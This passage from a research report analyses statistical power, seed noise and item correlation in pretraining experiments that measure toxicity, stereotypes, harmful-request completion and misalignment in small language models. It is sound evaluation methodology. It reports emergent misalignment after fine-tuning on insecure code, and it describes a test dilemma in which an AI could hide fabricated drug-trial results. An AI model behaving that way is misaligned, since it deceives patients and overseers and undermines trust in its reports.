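With only 30 scenarios, though, the formula is unreliable. It assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model never chooses the misaligned action in 30 scenarios, the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, which is clearly wrong. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0%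 to about 11%.

### Giving both models the same questions

When both models answer the same scenarios, as they nearly always do, only the scenarios where they choose differently affect the gap. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the variance per question as:

variance = share of questions on which the models differ − gap²

If κ is 0.5, as in PolyPythias, two models with rates near 45% would differ on about 25% of scenarios. Detecting a 5-point gap between them would then take about 770 scenarios instead of 1,550.

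Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing helped by a similar amount on most tests. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two models on the same questions is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. These tests all scored answers for correctness, so the rule may not hold for dispositions. It also fails on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing, because their answers are then nearly independent and pairing helps little. It would fail for the same reason with a small base model that can't follow the scenarios.

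Miller's example of a paired comparison overstates the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap. It gives 969, based on a variance of 1/9. But the example assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12, so the answer should be about 730.

Averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting its choices can further reduce the number of scenarios needed. Suppose the probability of the misaligned action is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios. Miller shows that rounding each probability to a definite choice then triples the variance. If the corpus shifts the average probability and the share of misaligned choices by the same number of points, averaging the probabilities would need only a third as many scenarios.

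### Questions that resemble each other

Scenarios based on the same essay tend to resemble each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten from different essays. If there are m scenarios per source and ρ is the correlation between scenarios from the same source, then:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If the 4,174 scenarios came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 2,200 independent scenarios, and the largest possible standard error would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points.

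Nobody has published this correlation for a misalignment test, and on capability tests it varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it for arithmetic problems made from the same template and for programming tasks from the same code repository. The table applies these correlations to 4,174 scenarios in groups of ten.

| Correlation within a source | Where the value comes from | Effective number of scenarios |
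|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Programming tasks from one repository | 3,100 |
| 0.1 | Assumed | 2,200 |
| 0.74 | Arithmetic problems from one template | 540 |

Adding new sources raises the effective number more than writing extra scenarios from the old ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten more scenarios per source would raise it from 2,200 to 2,900, while doubling the number of sources would raise it to 4,400.

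Ignoring how questions are grouped can make error bars far too small. Qiu drew many sets of 100 arithmetic problems and measured how much the scores varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, tripled after allowing for the grouping.

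For a comparison of corpora, the correlation that matters is between the *gaps* on different scenarios. If a source makes every model look worse, that effect cancels out. But if a corpus mainly changes answers about being shut down, the gaps on all the shutdown scenarios will be correlated.

The formula also can't account for anything all the scenarios share. One model wrote every scenario for Tice and colleagues, so we can't tell from their results how much the gap would change with another writer. Finding out requires having a different model or a person write some of the scenarios.

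### Combining runs, prompts and questions

For a comparison in which every model gets the same prompts and scenarios, a simple formula for the variance of the gap between two corpora is:

variance of the gap = 2S² ÷ R + P² ÷ V + Q² ÷ N

- S is the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus, and R is the number of runs per corpus.
- P is the standard deviation of the gap across prompts, and V is the number of prompts.
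- Q is the standard deviation of the gap across scenarios, and N is the effective number of scenarios.

The standard error is the square root of the total. The run term has a 2 because each corpus has its own runs. The other terms don't, because P and Q already describe the gap between the two corpora.

The formula assumes that:

- the runs are independent, and both corpora have the same seed noise;
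- the prompts and scenarios are random samples from all those the researcher wants to draw conclusions about;
- the three kinds of error are independent, so their variances add.

S should include only the seed noise that would remain on a very long test. A standard deviation measured on a few hundred scenarios also includes disagreements about individual scenarios, which Q already covers, so using it for S would make the error bar somewhat too wide.

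Researchers in educational testing have long used similar formulas. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies one branch of that work, generalizability theory, to language models that grade students' writing. The theory distinguishes errors that shift every score equally from errors that change the ranking. Only the second kind affects a comparison, so P measures variation in the gap and not in each model's score. Researchers estimate each kind of variation in a small pilot, then use the formula to predict the error of larger designs.

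If another language model grades the test, the noise estimate needs an extra term for the choice of grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in a safety benchmark, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance and graders' disagreements about particular items for another 17%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%, but the study used commercial assistants, and the prompt's share would probably be larger for small base models.

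The next table uses assumed values of 2 points for S, 2 points for P and 50 points for Q. A κ of 0.5 implies the value for Q. The scenarios are independent. The last column gives the smallest gap that the design would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Runs per corpus | Prompts | Scenarios | Standard error | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 4.1 | 11.5 |
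| 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4,000 | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 500 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

With one run per corpus and one prompt, using eight times as many scenarios barely helps, because seed noise alone leaves a standard error of 2.8 points (√8) however many scenarios and prompts the researcher adds. But 500 scenarios would be too few to pair with four runs per corpus, because the choice of scenarios would then be the largest source of error.

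Scenarios and prompts take very little compute. Testing a model on 4,000 scenarios with eight 300-token prompts each takes about 10 million tokens, compared with 40 billion to train it. It therefore makes sense to use as many good scenarios as possible before deciding on the number of runs, although leaving out noisy scenarios can improve the measurement.

### Do differences between seeds count as noise?

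Wang argues that variation between training seeds is an intuitive standard for judging a gap between models but not the correct statistical one, because two models that differ only in seed can really differ in ability, and a test that detects this is working properly. Wang found significant differences between such pairs more often than chance would produce on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and less often on HellaSwag.

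This is right for deciding which of two finished models is better. But a pretraining ablation is meant to show which *corpus* is better, so a real difference caused by the seed is still noise. The Natural Questions results are a good reason to include the run term, because they suggest that seeds can change a model's general performance on a test as well as its answers to particular questions.

When a model samples its answers at random, a researcher can estimate the resulting noise very precisely from how much the answers to each question vary. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five repetitions, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate based on the five average scores. But the method works only if chance affects each question separately, so it can't be relied on for training seeds, which can affect all the questions at once.

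### How many runs are enough?

If seed noise were known to be 2 points, the power calculation would give 2.5 runs per corpus for a 5-point gap, which rounds up to three. But researchers usually have to estimate seed noise from the same few runs. A t-test allows for this by requiring a larger gap when there are fewer runs. It would detect the 5-point gap only about 64% of the time with three runs per corpus, and about 84% with four.

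The table shows how many runs per corpus a t-test needs for at least 80% power. It leaves out errors from prompts and scenarios, so the numbers are minimums. The seed noise values are assumptions.

| Gap in points | Seed noise of 1 point | Seed noise of 2 points | Seed noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 36 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web text, found an unusually clear difference between its corpus and a rival one. It compared them using 400-million-parameter models, with five seeds for each corpus. The average scores on a set of capability benchmarks were 15.4% for its corpus and 14.2% for the rival, with standard deviations just under 0.4 points, and every run on its corpus beat every run on the rival. Because the 1.2-point gap was more than three times the seed noise, three runs per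 corpus would probably have been enough to detect it.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained three models for each combination of conditions and also found low seed noise, at most 0.66 points on an average of seven benchmarks. A single misalignment test may well be noisier than an average over several benchmarks.

Repeated runs are still unusual in larger experiments. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites recent comparisons of training methods at 1 billion to 8 billion parameters that used a single run per method. The paper used three seeds for most of its own models, but in one condition with 1.3 billion parameters, a run failed, leaving only two. A researcher who needs four runs should probably plan five in case one fails.

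Using the same seeds for both corpora might reduce the number of runs needed. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 520 million parameters on data repeated either 8 or 16 times, with six shared seeds in each of two experiments. Its published losses imply that matching the seeds lowered the variance of the difference by about 44% in one experiment and 20% in the other, but six pairs are too few to measure this reduction well. Matching also leaves fewer independent values for estimating the noise, so with two or three runs per corpus it could make a difference between the corpora harder to detect.

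### A few runs give a poor estimate of seed noise

A researcher could train a few models on one corpus, measure the seed noise and then decide how many more runs to buy. This works badly with only two or three runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is the estimate multiplied by these factors:

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
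| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |

Suppose two runs score 44% and 45%. The estimated seed noise is 0.7 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 23 points. Two similar scores are therefore very weak evidence that training is stable.

The number of runs needed is even more uncertain, because it depends on the square of the seed noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated a standard deviation of about 4.4 points from three fine-tuning runs, and calculated that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per condition. That number would range from about three to about 400 across the confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs.

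Confidence intervals based on a few runs also need a larger multiplier on the standard error. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares model architectures with three seeds each and correctly uses 4.30 instead of 1.96 for its 95% intervals.

If several corpora have similar seed noise, pooling their runs makes the estimate of that noise much more precise. Three runs on each of four corpora estimate it about as well as nine runs on one. DataDecide has three seeds for each of its 25 corpora, which would narrow the interval to between 0.84 and 1.24 times the estimate. Anyone could therefore measure seed noise fairly precisely, without training anything, by giving DataDecide's released models a misalignment test. The result might not apply to corpora with unusual amounts of text about AI.

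### What the formula implies for the known effects

The table applies the formula to the base models that Tice and colleagues tested on the 2,671 article questions. Their reported errors imply that prompts contribute a standard error of about 2.2 points to each comparison with the unfiltered model. The choice of questions contributes about 1.3 points, assuming ten questions per source, a correlation of 0.1 and disagreement on a quarter of the questions. The table shows each gap divided by the total standard error, for three assumed levels of seed noise. A value of about 2 or more is significant at the 5% level.

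| Change in training data | Gap in points | Seed noise of 1 point | Seed noise of 2 points | Seed noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment documents added | 36 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| AI-related text filtered out | 14 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Misalignment documents added | 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last row changes most from the earlier estimates. The effect of the misalignment documents was nearly three standard errors when counting only variation between prompts, but it is borderline once seed noise is included, even at 1 point.

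### Rare behaviours in sampled text

When a model writes freely, the behaviour of interest may appear once in a thousand samples or not at all. If a classifier flags none of n independent samples, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of n clean samples would have a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

With 1,000 clean samples, the researcher can rule out rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out rates above 0.03% takes 10,000.

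Comparing two models takes more samples. Suppose the model trained on corpus A produces no flagged texts in 1,000 samples and the model trained on corpus B produces three in 1,000. If the true rates were equal, each flagged text would be equally likely to come from either model, so all three would come from the same model a quarter of the time. If one model produces no flagged texts, the other must produce at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

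Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate with 80% power takes about 2,300 samples per model. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500, because events ten times rarer need about ten times as many samples.

Classifier errors can increase the number of samples needed even more. If the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, the rates of 0.1% and 0.2% become about 1.1% and 1.2%. The false alarms affect both models equally, so they don't bias the gap much, but they add so much noise that the comparison needs about 180,000 samples per model. Small models can generate that much text with little compute, but checking the flagged samples by hand would require reading about 2,000 for each model.

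These figures also assume independent samples. If 1,000 samples come from 50 openings with 20 continuations each, they may miss a behaviour that only certain openings trigger. If 1% of openings trigger it, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 will. A thousand openings with one continuation each would almost certainly include at least one that triggers it.

For very rare behaviours, it may be better not to rely on samples but to measure the probability that the model gives to fixed examples of hostile or deceptive text. A change from one in a million to one in 100,000 would be easy to see in the probabilities, but 10,000 samples from either model would probably contain no examples. However, this method measures only the sentences the researcher chose, and a model could become more likely to write hostile text in other words.

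## Which dispositions have been detected in models of about a billion parameters or fewer?

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made models with 124 million parameters much less toxic by changing how they pretrained them. They used 3.32 billion tokens, so a run needs about a fortieth of the compute of training a 400-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. Other groups have since measured toxicity, stereotypes and the tendency to go along with harmful requests in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the effects are large, but few of these studies repeated their pretraining runs.

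### Tagging toxic text

Korbak and colleagues wanted their model to learn from toxic text without imitating it. They scored every sentence in the training data with a toxicity classifier and put a marker before nearly all of them, "good" if the score was below a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The model therefore learned which kind of text follows each marker. To generate text, they started with the good marker and blocked the model from producing either marker.

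They drew 4,096 samples from each model without any other prompt and averaged the classifier's probability that a sample was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for standard pretraining and 0.0011 with tagging, about a thirteenth as much. If every score had been 0 or 1, these averages would mean about 58 toxic samples from the first model and four or five from the second. Sampling error can't explain the gap, which would be almost seven standard errors even if the scores were as spread out as these averages allow.

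Seed noise is harder to rule out, because Korbak and colleagues report no repeated pretraining runs. They ran an automated search for prompts that provoke toxic text ten times per model and fine-tuning on language tasks three times, but the error bars from those repeats don't measure variation between pretraining runs. For the toxicity gap to be only two standard deviations of the difference between two runs, single runs would need a standard deviation of 0.0046, a third of the baseline score. I think that much variation is unlikely, though a few repeat pretraining runs would have settled the question.

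The low score also depends partly on the good marker in the prompt, since the same model would presumably write more toxic text after the bad marker. The researchers also tried filtering, which is closer to an ordinary pretraining ablation. They discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the others to keep the number of tokens the same. This also cut toxicity a great deal, but it harmed general capability more than tagging did.

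The two other tasks were avoiding personal information and following the standard style guide for Python code. For personal information, software counted email addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character of generated text. Because it also counted the names of people, places and organisations, an ordinary news story would score badly. For code, a checker counted style violations per character. Code style is a disposition in the same sense as toxicity, even though it has no moral content, because a model that can write tidy code may still tend to write untidy code.

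Tagging helped on all three tasks, and filtering beat it only on code style. Tagging from the start worked better than introducing the markers halfway through. On personal information, tagging from the start scored 0.0013 and tagging from halfway scored 0.0018, where lower is better. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, alignment documents worked better when introduced later than when included from the start.

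### When the more toxic base model becomes the less toxic assistant

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added toxic text. They trained models with the OLMo-1B design on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained two models with different seeds on each mixture, and each run took at most about 190 H100 hours. The twelve runs together therefore used little more than a tenth of the compute of one run by Tice and colleagues.

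The models then continued 3,000 openings from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, many of them hateful, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains openings that had led an older model to write toxic text. A commercial classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. With 10% 4chan text, the average score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. A few thousand samples are enough to measure these increases because provocative openings often lead to toxic text. The choice of openings gives each increase a standard error of at most about 1.3 points.

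The chart of ToxiGen scores has error bars of one standard deviation, but Li and colleagues don't state whether they calculated it across seeds, openings or samples. A deviation across the two seeds would be a very rough estimate of how much scores vary between seeds, and one across openings or samples wouldn't measure that variation.

The pattern across mixtures is better evidence. Base-model toxicity on ToxiGen rose as the share of 4chan text grew from 0% to 20%. If it rose at every step, the probability of the five mixtures falling in that order by chance is 1 in 120. Every mixture averaged 51% or 52% on eight capability benchmarks, so a difference in fluency is unlikely to explain the increase.

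A developer choosing a corpus from these scores would pick the one without 4chan text. But the choice looks wrong once the models have had some treatment to make them less toxic, as the ToxiGen scores show:

| Treatment of the base model | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 39.3 | 37.6 |
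| Training on pairs of better and worse responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model generates text. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so toxicity is easier to suppress without affecting anything else. In support of this, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity recognised toxic statements slightly better when its training data included 4chan.

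The reversals after the prompt and after ordinary fine-tuning are only 3 points and 2 points, which seed noise could easily produce. Those after steering and after training on pairs are much larger. The researchers picked the 10% mixture because it did best after steering, which somewhat exaggerates its advantage, but every reported mixture with 4chan text beat the clean one after training on pairs. The advantage doesn't seem to require a loss of fluency. With weak steering, the 10% model was less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the clean model with medium steering.

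The base-model measurement was probably correct in this case, but the ranking of base models does not necessarily carry over to the assistants made from them.

### Harmful requests at 1.7 billion parameters

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a larger set of changes on SafeLM, a family of 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on educational web text, mathematics and code. They used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that the text explained the danger. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons. They also inserted a warning marker at random places in harmful text.

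The researchers tested base models by rewriting harmful requests as openings for the model to complete. The attack success rate, or share of tests in which the model produced harmful text, was 44% after standard pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. This gap would be doubtful only if the standard deviation between seeds were about 12 points or more. However, much of the added text shows someone declining a harmful request, so it resembles the test, as do the alignment documents of Tice and colleagues.

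After instruction tuning that included safety examples, all the models had rates near zero. A short round of further training on school mathematics problems then brought the differences back. The researchers used this last stage to compare versions of the data:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
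| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

Including the warning markers and using them during generation to discard risky continuations lowered the rate to about 8%, so part of that last drop comes from how the researchers generated text.

Maini and colleagues conclude that filtering alone makes a model less safe, because the model never learns how to respond to harmful material. This fits Li and colleagues' findings. However, the evidence is a 5-point difference, apparently between single training runs, and noise could explain it if the standard deviation between runs is about 2 points. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is much less likely to be noise, since the standard deviation would have to be nearly 7 points to explain it.

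For SafeLM, testing the base models gave the right ranking, while testing straight after instruction tuning would have shown no difference. In the 4chan experiment, the base-model test was misleading, perhaps because that experiment varied the amount of bad text, whereas SafeLM's data also included examples of how to respond to such text.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied timing with the same model size and the same kinds of safety data. The researchers trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced it, the models trained only on safe text. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the safety data arrived after 20% or 60%. When the researchers used the warning markers to steer generation, introducing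 the data at the start was best.

The attack rates appear only in charts, so the effects are hard to compare with those above. The chart captions mention five seeds, but the method description suggests these are five rounds of sampling from the same model. Five pretraining runs per schedule are also unlikely because each run took roughly 5,000 GPU hours (32 H100s for six or seven days).

Sam and colleagues found that more safety data didn't consistently give a safer model, and they take this as a sign that timing matters apart from the amount of data. But chance could produce the same result, because if all four schedules were equally good, one of the two middle ones would still come out safest half the time. They saw a similar pattern after instruction tuning, but those models came from the same pretraining runs, so a run that was safer by chance would look safer at both stages.

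### Stereotypes across 25 corpora and ten seeds

Ordinary corpora differ far less than these purpose-built ones. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a disposition across many ordinary corpora and many seeds. It covers 1-billion-parameter models trained on the 25 DataDecide corpora, with one run per corpus, and 410-million-parameter PolyPythias models trained on a single corpus with ten seeds. Its estimate of seed noise therefore comes from smaller models and different data than its comparison of corpora.

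The researchers used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs, and 2,106 items from StereoSet, a similar test. A higher score on either means the model favors the stereotype more often. Across the ten seeds, the standard deviation was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet.

For five mixtures of the Dolma and DCLM corpora, the StereoSet scores were:

- 60.97% for Dolma alone;
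- 61.82% with 25% DCLM;
- 61.40% with 50% DCLM;
- 63.49% with 75% DCLM;
- 61.92% for DCLM alone.

This may be seed noise rather than the non-monotonic effect of mixing that Yahia and colleagues describe. With seed noise of 0.84 points, five identical corpora would produce results with a range of at least 2.5 points about a fifth of the time.

Quality filtering gave one larger difference. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM. These changes are 2.2 and 1.1 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. On its own, the first would narrowly pass the usual significance test, but it is one of many comparisons among 25 corpora. If the noise on StereoSet is really 0.84 points, confirming a 2-point difference would take four or five runs per corpus.

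The results for particular kinds of bias are noisier still. When the researchers removed individual sources from Dolma, the StereoSet score for religion rose every time. But every comparison uses the same full-Dolma run as its baseline, and only 79 items concern religion. If that run happened to score low, all the comparisons would shift upward.

These data also help answer a question the original PolyPythias study left open, whether seeds change a model's general level of bias or only its answers to particular items. If models from different seeds agree with a κ of 0.5, disagreements over individual items alone would give standard deviations of about 0.85 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.75 on StereoSet. The observed standard deviation is close to this on StereoSet and higher on CrowS-Pairs, but ten runs are too few to be sure that the CrowS-Pairs difference is real. Different seeds also looked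 least biased on the two tests. Most of the seed noise in these stereotype scores may therefore come from answers to individual items, and a longer test would reduce it.

Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19 points between the highest and lowest seeds, but this difference could also be noise. With only 72 pairs in the category, disagreements over individual pairs would produce a range of about 13 points among ten seeds. A somewhat larger range wouldn't be surprising for the most variable of several categories.

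Small models seem to pick up these stereotypes from their corpora. Yahia and colleagues counted how often the relevant words occurred near each other in samples of the training data. Models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more often when its words occurred together more often, even after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent in untrained models and clear from about step 2,000. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in bias happened in the first 7% of pretraining, so short runs might be enough to measure it.

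Whether a bias is detected still depends on the test. On BBQ, where the model answers with a letter, the 1B and 7B OLMo 2 models strongly preferred certain letters and had bias scores near zero, although the same models showed bias on the sentence tests.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a deliberately small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences lowered stereotype scores and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about equally but lowered stereotype scores less, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the drop in those scores. The same control would be useful in any experiment that filters a corpus. The study also reports how scores vary over four seeds, but for a different method of reducing bias.

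Another way to repeat a comparison is to change the architecture. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) trained three model designs on each of three corpora and compared the bias in the text the models generated, including any tendency to prescribe too many or too few opioids to certain patients. If one corpus led to more bias in all three designs, an unlucky run would be a less likely explanation. But the spread between designs includes the effect of the architecture, so it doesn't measure seed noise.

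### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

None of these experiments tests whether a small model can have a general tendency towards misaligned behaviour. The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated questions.

It isn't clear how small a model can be and still become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Only two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did with only one seed. In one base model with 30 billion parameters, the effect was 0.34 on a ten-point scale with the first seed and 1.00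 with the second, so a single run could have suggested either that the model became misaligned or that it didn't. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite earlier work that found uniformly low rates of misalignment in models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

However, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies as finding emergent misalignment consistently across model sizes, including after training on bad medical and financial advice. The type of training data may explain much of this disagreement, because harmful advice seems to produce emergent misalignment more readily than insecure code does.

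Askin and colleagues also produced an abstract version of the effect in a model with the GPT-2-small design, which Korbak and colleagues used. They pretrained it on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence. They labelled one answer to each task "aligned" and fine-tuned the model to give it everywhere. They then fine-tuned the model to give the other, "misaligned" answer for one task on one topic. It began to give misaligned answers elsewhere too, more often for the same task on new topics than for new tasks.

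Even a very small network can therefore learn a tendency that spreads beyond its training examples. When the pretraining data included more of the "misaligned" answers, the effects of later fine-tuning on a hard task spread more widely. But neither answer was harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that a model of this size can represent anything like an intention to deceive.

Ordinary corpora are also unlikely to produce effects like these. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each model only on 5,400 examples of the same behaviour. In a web corpus, comparable examples would be scattered among billions of unrelated tokens, and two corpora might contain nearly the same number of them. The open models in such studies have also had far more pretraining than a small ablation provides, and many already act as assistants. A 400-million-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens may not have learned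 a consistent way of behaving as an AI assistant, so fine-tuning would have less to change.

### What each study measured

The table compares the main results from pretraining experiments, including the pronoun-swapping experiment by Sellam and colleagues, which is still by far the best replicated. The last column uses the two-standard-deviation rule from the earlier table of effects, but allows for averaging where a study had several runs per condition. That column does not account for errors from prompts and items.

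| Study | Disposition | Parameters | Change in training data | Scores | Runs per condition | Measured seed noise | Seed noise that could hide the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | Gender bias (correlation) | 110 million | Pronouns swapped late in training | 0.42 → 0.26 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Korbak and colleagues | Toxicity (0 to 1) | 124 million | Sentences tagged | 0.0141 → 0.0011 | 1 reported | None | 0.0046 |
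| Li and colleagues | Toxicity, ToxiGen (0 to 100) | 1 billion | 10% 4chan text | 41 → 50 | 2 | Unclear | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts (0 to 100) | 1 billion | 10% 4chan text | 31 → 46 | 2 | Unclear | 7 |
| Yahia and colleagues | Stereotypes, StereoSet | 1 billion | 75% DCLM mixture instead of Dolma | 61.0% → 63.5% | 1 | 0.8 points, at 410 million | 0.9 points |
| Yahia and colleagues | Stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs | 1 billion | Stricter quality filter | Up 3.7 points | 1 | 1.2 points, at 410 million | 1.3 points |
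| Maini and colleagues | Completing harmful requests | 1.7 billion | Safety data and warning markers | 44% → 11% | 1 reported | None | 12 points |
| Sam and colleagues | Completing harmful requests | 1.7 billion | Timing of safety data | Charts only | Probably 1 | None | Unknown |

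## Which dispositions may appear only in larger models?

Two corpora may have the same effect on small models and different effects on larger ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like such a case. Adding moral commentary to a corpus lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 18 points in a model with 3 billion parameters but by only 2 points in one with 1.7 billion. If the small model lacks the trait, more seeds and more questions won't detect it. But the small model may also have the trait without the test revealing it.

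### Moral commentary from the start of pretraining

Minder and colleagues wanted a model to learn its values throughout pretraining, from an assistant's comments on the training text, instead of leaving them to post-training. They used a classifier to find the harmful documents in 500 billion tokens of text and matched them with harmless documents totaling the same number of tokens. Together these made up about 10% of all documents. They inserted a comment at a random point in each of these documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and gave the assistant's reflections on the text so far. Another language model wrote them to fit a "constitution" of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and harm.

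A special marker came before each comment, and the same marker introduced the assistant's replies in post-training. This was meant to connect the assistant with the voice in the comments.

The researchers trained five versions at each size:

- ordinary pretraining;
- pretraining that skipped the harmful documents;
- comments throughout pretraining (early comments);
- comments only in the last stage (late comments);
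- comments throughout and again in the last stage.

All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with replies written in the same voice as the comments.

One test has 678 questions about the constitution, each offering four actions, only one of which follows the relevant article. In one question, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme. The right answer is to publish the data and let people decide. The wrong answers are to enrol everybody automatically, shame those who haven't joined, or make people feel indebted by giving them a free gift. Of the 678 questions, 217 are classed as hard because a small reference model usually got them wrong when it couldn't see the constitution.

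The other test used two-action dilemmas that the training data never targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug.

The table shows how many points better the models with early comments did after post-training:

| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
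|---|---|---|---|
| New dilemmas | Ordinary pretraining | 2 | 18 |
| New dilemmas | Late comments | 4 | 19 |
| All constitution questions | Ordinary pretraining | 11 | 11.5 |
| All constitution questions | Late comments | 9 | About the same |
| Hard constitution questions | Ordinary pretraining | 6 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions | Late comments | 7 | 14 |

The smaller model learned something from the comments, since it chose the action that fits the constitution 37% of the time, compared with 26% after ordinary pretraining and 25% for guessing. But this hardly affected its choices in the new dilemmas. Each choice in a dilemma also favours some values over others, so the researchers used the choices to rank 16 values for each model. Early comments moved truthfulness and justice to the top at 3 billion parameters, but at 1.7 billion truthfulness ranked 13th in all five versions.

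On resistance to harmful requests, by contrast, the five versions ranked in a similar order at both sizes, and late comments worked at least as well as early ones. This fits the results of Maini and colleagues, who also found large differences in harmful completions at 1.7 billion parameters.

### How solid is the growth?

Minder and colleagues trained one model per version at each size, and their confidence intervals leave out seed noise. The growth from 2 to 18 points therefore depends on four runs. If seed noise gives each run's score a standard deviation of S, the growth has a standard deviation of 2S. If S were 4 points, the 16-point growth would be only two standard deviations. Seed noise that large is possible, but it is more than Yahia and colleagues found for stereotypes.

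The growth from 7 to 14 points on the hard questions is much weaker evidence. There are only 217 of these questions, so the choice of questions alone gives the growth a standard error of at least about 4.6 points. Small models would also be expected to do badly on questions chosen because another small model got them wrong.

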